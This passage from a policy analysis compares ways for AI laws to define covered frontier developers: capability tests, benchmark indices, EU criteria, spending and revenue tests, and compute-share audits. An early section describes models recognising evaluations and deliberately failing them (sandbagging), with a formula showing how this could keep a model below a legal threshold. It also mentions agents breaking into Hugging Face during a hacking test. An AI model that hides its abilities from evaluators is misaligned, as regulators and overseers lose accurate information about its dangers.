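These objections apply to using tests to choose which developers to regulate, but much less to a law that chooses developers by some other measure and then requires them to run tests.

Results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. The best models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when the models were given one token budget. When the budget was 20 times larger, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. If the legal threshold were 8 hours, the same model would be exempt when tested on the smaller budget and covered when tested on the larger one. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the budget, the tools and the number of attempts as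 well as the score.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. How much this matters depends on the test. If evaluators want to know whether an agent would sabotage its owner's code, a model that recognises the test can simply behave well. If they want to know whether it could write such code at all, it would have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The measured success rate would then be

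measured rate = p × (1 − r)

where p is the model's true success rate and r is the share of tests that it recognises and deliberately fails. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task 60 per cent of the time, and the law covers models that succeed at least half the time. If the model recognises and fails a quarter of the tests, its measured rate is 45 per cent and the law doesn't apply.

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, or fine-tune the model on the tested task so that an ability is harder to hide. Both make testing more expensive, and realistic tests can be dangerous. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

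### One score for general ability

A law could instead set its threshold on a general index of ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) propose that the US government measure frontier models with a single metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They would include some private benchmarks, because developers can't train a model for questions they have never seen. They want the measurements mainly to help officials adjust other rules, but a law could also use the index to define which models it covers.

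*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines benchmarks in a similar way, and scores GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A threshold at 2.0 would cover GPT-5 however little compute OpenAI used. It would also mark roughly the same level of capability even as algorithms improve. Outsiders can test a released model without knowing anything about its training, so a threshold of this kind would have avoided the uncertainty over whether GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed 10^26 FLOP.

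A developer would learn its model's exact score only after training, which is too late for security rules that apply during training. General ability is also a poor guide to specialised dangers. A model that designs viruses but can't hold a conversation would score close to zero. Scores can also overstate ability, since heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Models eventually reach the top of any benchmark, so an organisation has to keep adding harder ones and rescaling the index. With each revision, that organisation could change which companies the law covers.

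### Europe's list of criteria

The EU's AI Act already provides an alternative to its compute threshold. When the European Commission considers designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, it has to take into account seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
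- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market;
- the number of registered end users.

The Annex doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, and it gives hardly any figures. Officials could therefore have designated an efficient reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1 based on its benchmark results, but a company can't tell from the list whether its own model qualifies. The Commission also needs evidence, which it will often get only after a model's release.

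The main figure in the Annex is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The law presumes that a model available to at least that many has a high impact on the market. But user numbers are a bad measure of how dangerous a model is. The unreleased model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no public users, while a harmless translation model could easily have 10,000 business customers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably count the model's users, because people can copy the file and run it on their own machines.

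American lawmakers have considered designation too. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would make certain developers report to the Commerce Secretary, opens with a provision on designating covered models. An American agency might have less freedom than the European Commission to decide what a vague definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two relevant legal doctrines. Under Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

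### Hooker's percentile and risk index

Sara Hooker recommended replacing fixed thresholds with a percentile, so that the law would cover a set share of the models released each year. Regulators wouldn't need to forecast compute growth, and one enormous training run couldn't raise the threshold so far that it exempted every other model.

In the earlier invented example of 130 models released in one year, a rule for the top 15 per cent by compute would cover 19 models: the four flagships and the 15 from other large companies. It would leave out the video generators and the start-ups' models. But if hobbyists published another 130 tiny models, the rule would cover 39, including the video generators and a dozen models from start-ups, though none of these had become more dangerous. The regulator would have to define which models count towards the total. It also couldn't calculate the cutoff until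 the year was over, unless it used the previous year's figures.

Hooker also proposed a composite risk index, which would combine compute with other measures. Which models it covered would depend on how it combined them. Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 10 on compute, biological skill and reach, and covers those with an average of at least 5. A popular chatbot with scores of 7, 2 and 9 averages 6 and is covered, while a specialised biological tool with scores of 1, 10 and 1 averages 4 and is not. Using each model's highest score instead would cover the tool, but also every model that is merely popular. Lawmakers would still have to make a political choice about which risks matter when they set the weights and the method of combination.

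### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should base its coverage on the size of the developer rather than the properties of the model. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Covered research is limited to work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

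They start with how the United States regulates banks and medicines. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's products change all the time, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so many of the rules depend on the bank's size and nature. They think AI companies are more like banks. A company keeps modifying its models, connects them to new software and has to defend them against new attacks, so a model that was safe at release may not stay safe.

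Regulating the company also covers risks that don't come from any one large model. For example, a company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government train its own powerful models. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system, each below any compute threshold. Or it might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the company's other systems and staff.

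Regulating companies rather than models also avoids some awkward definitions, such as when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in all their models, and report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability. These requirements would apply whether the company called the result a new model or an update.

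A regulator can tell early whether a company meets the test, since the test includes planned spending, and much of the evidence is in the company's accounts. Measuring the spending still takes some judgement. An engineer may split their time between a chatbot and a search engine, and the questions Casper and colleagues raise about how to count failed runs and teacher models apply to spending as well as to compute. But few companies spend close to $1 billion, so most cases would be clear.

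A company could try to evade the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators, for example, use tests of common control. So few firms work at the frontier that an artificial split would be easy to notice.

#### The small firm with a dangerous model

The more serious objection is that a company can build a dangerous model without spending much. Magic's second training run cost about $4 million, 1/250 of the sample threshold, and produced a model that beat every publicly available base model on Magic's own tests. The rule would also exclude a small biotechnology company, both because it spends too little and because its tools don't perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

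Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. They think restricting who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

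A threshold in dollars also becomes less useful over time. If chips and algorithms keep improving at the rates assumed earlier, about $16 million of compute will achieve in three years what $1 billion achieves now. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold. That is plausible if the aim is to find the companies at the frontier, since they keep spending more, but much less plausible if the aim is to find everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

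#### Small models or small companies?

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, researchers who have both worked at OpenAI, publicly disagreed about compute thresholds based on FLOP, which Achiam criticised and Shavit defended as a way to protect smaller models. A spending test protects small companies instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule covers a rich company's small model but not a start-up's large one, whereas a compute threshold covers only the start-up's model.

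Shavit's point is strongest for ordinary small models, which are numerous and mostly well behind the frontier. Making their developers comply with rules written for the largest laboratories would be wasteful. But the same exemption covers small models distilled from a leading one, and the efficient Claude models that fell below 10^26 operations in 2026.

### Size tests in state laws and federal bills

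California, New York and Illinois already use a compute threshold for all their duties and add a revenue test for the heavier ones. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a better measure of whether a company can pay for compliance than of whether it can build something dangerous. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so if Aramco trained a large enough model, its oil sales alone could bring it under the heavier duties. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research but sold nothing would not meet the revenue test.

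The federal bills of 2026 vary this design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two tiers for larger companies, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The table compares the size tests.

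| Rule | Revenue | AI spending | Training compute also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | None | Over 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Over 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Over 10^26 |
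| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | Over $1 billion a year | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million a year from AI, or the spending test | Over $1 billion a year, or the revenue test | Over 10^25 |

The FRONTIER Act's lower spending figure averages about $333 million a year over three years. A start-up with a model above 10^26 operations, $50 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in yearly research spending has only the lighter duties in California. After three such years, it would be a large developer under the bill and would need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would also face assessments by government-licensed verification organisations. A laboratory with no revenue would remain outside both tiers however much it spent, because a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests.

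The bill's framework duties apply to a developer's "frontier models", so they would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however rich the company. The size tests only affect how heavy the duties are for developers that already meet the compute threshold.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set them at the level that best separates developers who present catastrophic risk from those who don't, taking advances in algorithms into account. If those advances let developers produce a dangerous ability with only 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to match. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

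The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft largely follows the state laws' definitions but adds a revenue threshold to the basic category of "frontier developer". A company with a very large model and little revenue could therefore have no duties under the draft, while California would at least require a transparency report. For large frontier developers, the draft uses the states' figure of $500 million in revenue, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The draft would also override state laws.

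Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The definition of "advanced" matters more in a licensing law than in a reporting law, because a misclassified model would either need approval unnecessarily or be released without any check.

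The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a frontier-model law that can adapt as technology changes, and gives no compute or revenue figure. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, and a limit on it could cover all the compute a company uses for research instead of one training run.

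### Counting a company's whole research effort

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, have outlined possible rules of this kind. They want governments to be able to control when AI systems above a given level of ability appear. One option would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent respectively. If both are shares of the company's total, at most 5 per cent remains for everything else.

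Auditors would not have to judge whether a project really was safety research. The company would have to publish the project's code and results, with limited exceptions, so it would gain little by hiding a valuable discovery there. Officials would measure the models' abilities regularly and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option would cap risk itself, as judged by independent assessors, at, for instance, 1 per cent existential risk per month. That is a loose limit, since 1 per cent a month compounds to 11.4 per cent over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider capping risk the ideal option but acknowledge that it would take longer to prepare and that risk assessments are subjective.

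Two of them have since described how to measure the shares, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of compute without a limit and 20 per cent with one.

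A company-wide compute total includes experiments, abandoned runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, much of which a threshold on one model's training can miss. GPT-5 probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI's research spending was rising, and a company-wide total would have shown the increase. The total is also measured in chip-hours, so nobody has to estimate what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

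Cheating is the main concern. A company could label capabilities work as something else, or rent chips that don't appear in its log. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, sampled in proportion to the compute they use. If a share f of that compute is mislabelled, and readers can recognise a mislabelled project when they see one, the chance of catching at least one is

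1 − (1 − f)^30

That is 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

Limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research doesn't limit the total. A company that cut that share from 66 to 20 per cent, but acquired five times as many chips, would do about 50 per cent more capabilities research than before. Better algorithms would let it achieve even more with the same compute. The system would also be far too elaborate for small companies, so lawmakers would still need a simpler test to decide who has to keep the log. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention yearly spending on compute as one possible test.

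### The options compared

| Measure | When the answer is known | Cost of finding out | Main way it fails | Whom it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, roughly | Low | Better algorithms; work outside the count | Developers of large models |
| Capability tests | During or after training | High | Weak testing; models that recognise tests | Developers of models with the tested ability |
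| General benchmark index | After training | Moderate | Training for the benchmarks; narrow dangers | Developers of generally capable models |
| Annex XIII designation | Usually after release | High for officials | Lack of evidence or staff | Whoever the Commission picks |
| Percentile of models | After the year's releases | Moderate | Many tiny models distort the ranking | Developers of the year's largest models |
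| Composite risk index | When its last component is known | Moderate to high | Arbitrary weights | Depends on the weights |
| Number of users | After release | Low, unless weights are public | Unreleased and stolen models | Developers of popular models |
| Research spending | Before training | Low | Cheap dangerous models | Large laboratories |
| Revenue | After each financial year | Very low | Rich laboratories with no sales | Established companies |
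| Total research compute | Continuously | High | Mislabelled work; undeclared chips | Companies with many chips |

### A combined rule for three developers

Since spending, compute and capability tests fail in different ways, a law could use all three, with each leading to a different duty:

- A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research must publish a safety framework, secure its systems and report regularly on all its models.
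- Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must give it a short standard test for dangerous abilities.
- Any developer must add safeguards if a test finds a dangerous ability in its model, or if the regulator designates the model on other evidence.

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough. The table applies the rule to three hypothetical developers. California's law covers none of them, because none has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

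| Developer | Yearly research spending | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Duties under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $4 billion | Efficient general model, good at hacking | 5 × 10^25 | Framework, security, reports, test and safeguards |
| Video company | $200 million | Harmless video generator | 2 × 10^25 | One test |
| Small software firm | $20 million | Coding model, good at hacking | 10^24 | None until the regulator designates the model |

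Even if the laboratory trained its next model with less than 10^25 FLOP, its spending would keep it in the first group. The video company's model costs about $28 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, so even a $1 million test would add less than 4 per cent to that cost. The company would have no further duties once the model had passed.

The small firm is the difficult case because neither its compute nor the roughly $1.4 million cost of its training run would attract attention. The regulator would have to learn about the model from an outside researcher, an incident or its own tests of newly released models. If a basic automated test costs $50,000, testing 1,000 new models a year would cost $50 million. A government could afford that, and the tests would probably find this model. But the regulator would find it after release, and if the firm had published the weights, attackers might already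 have copies without any safeguards.
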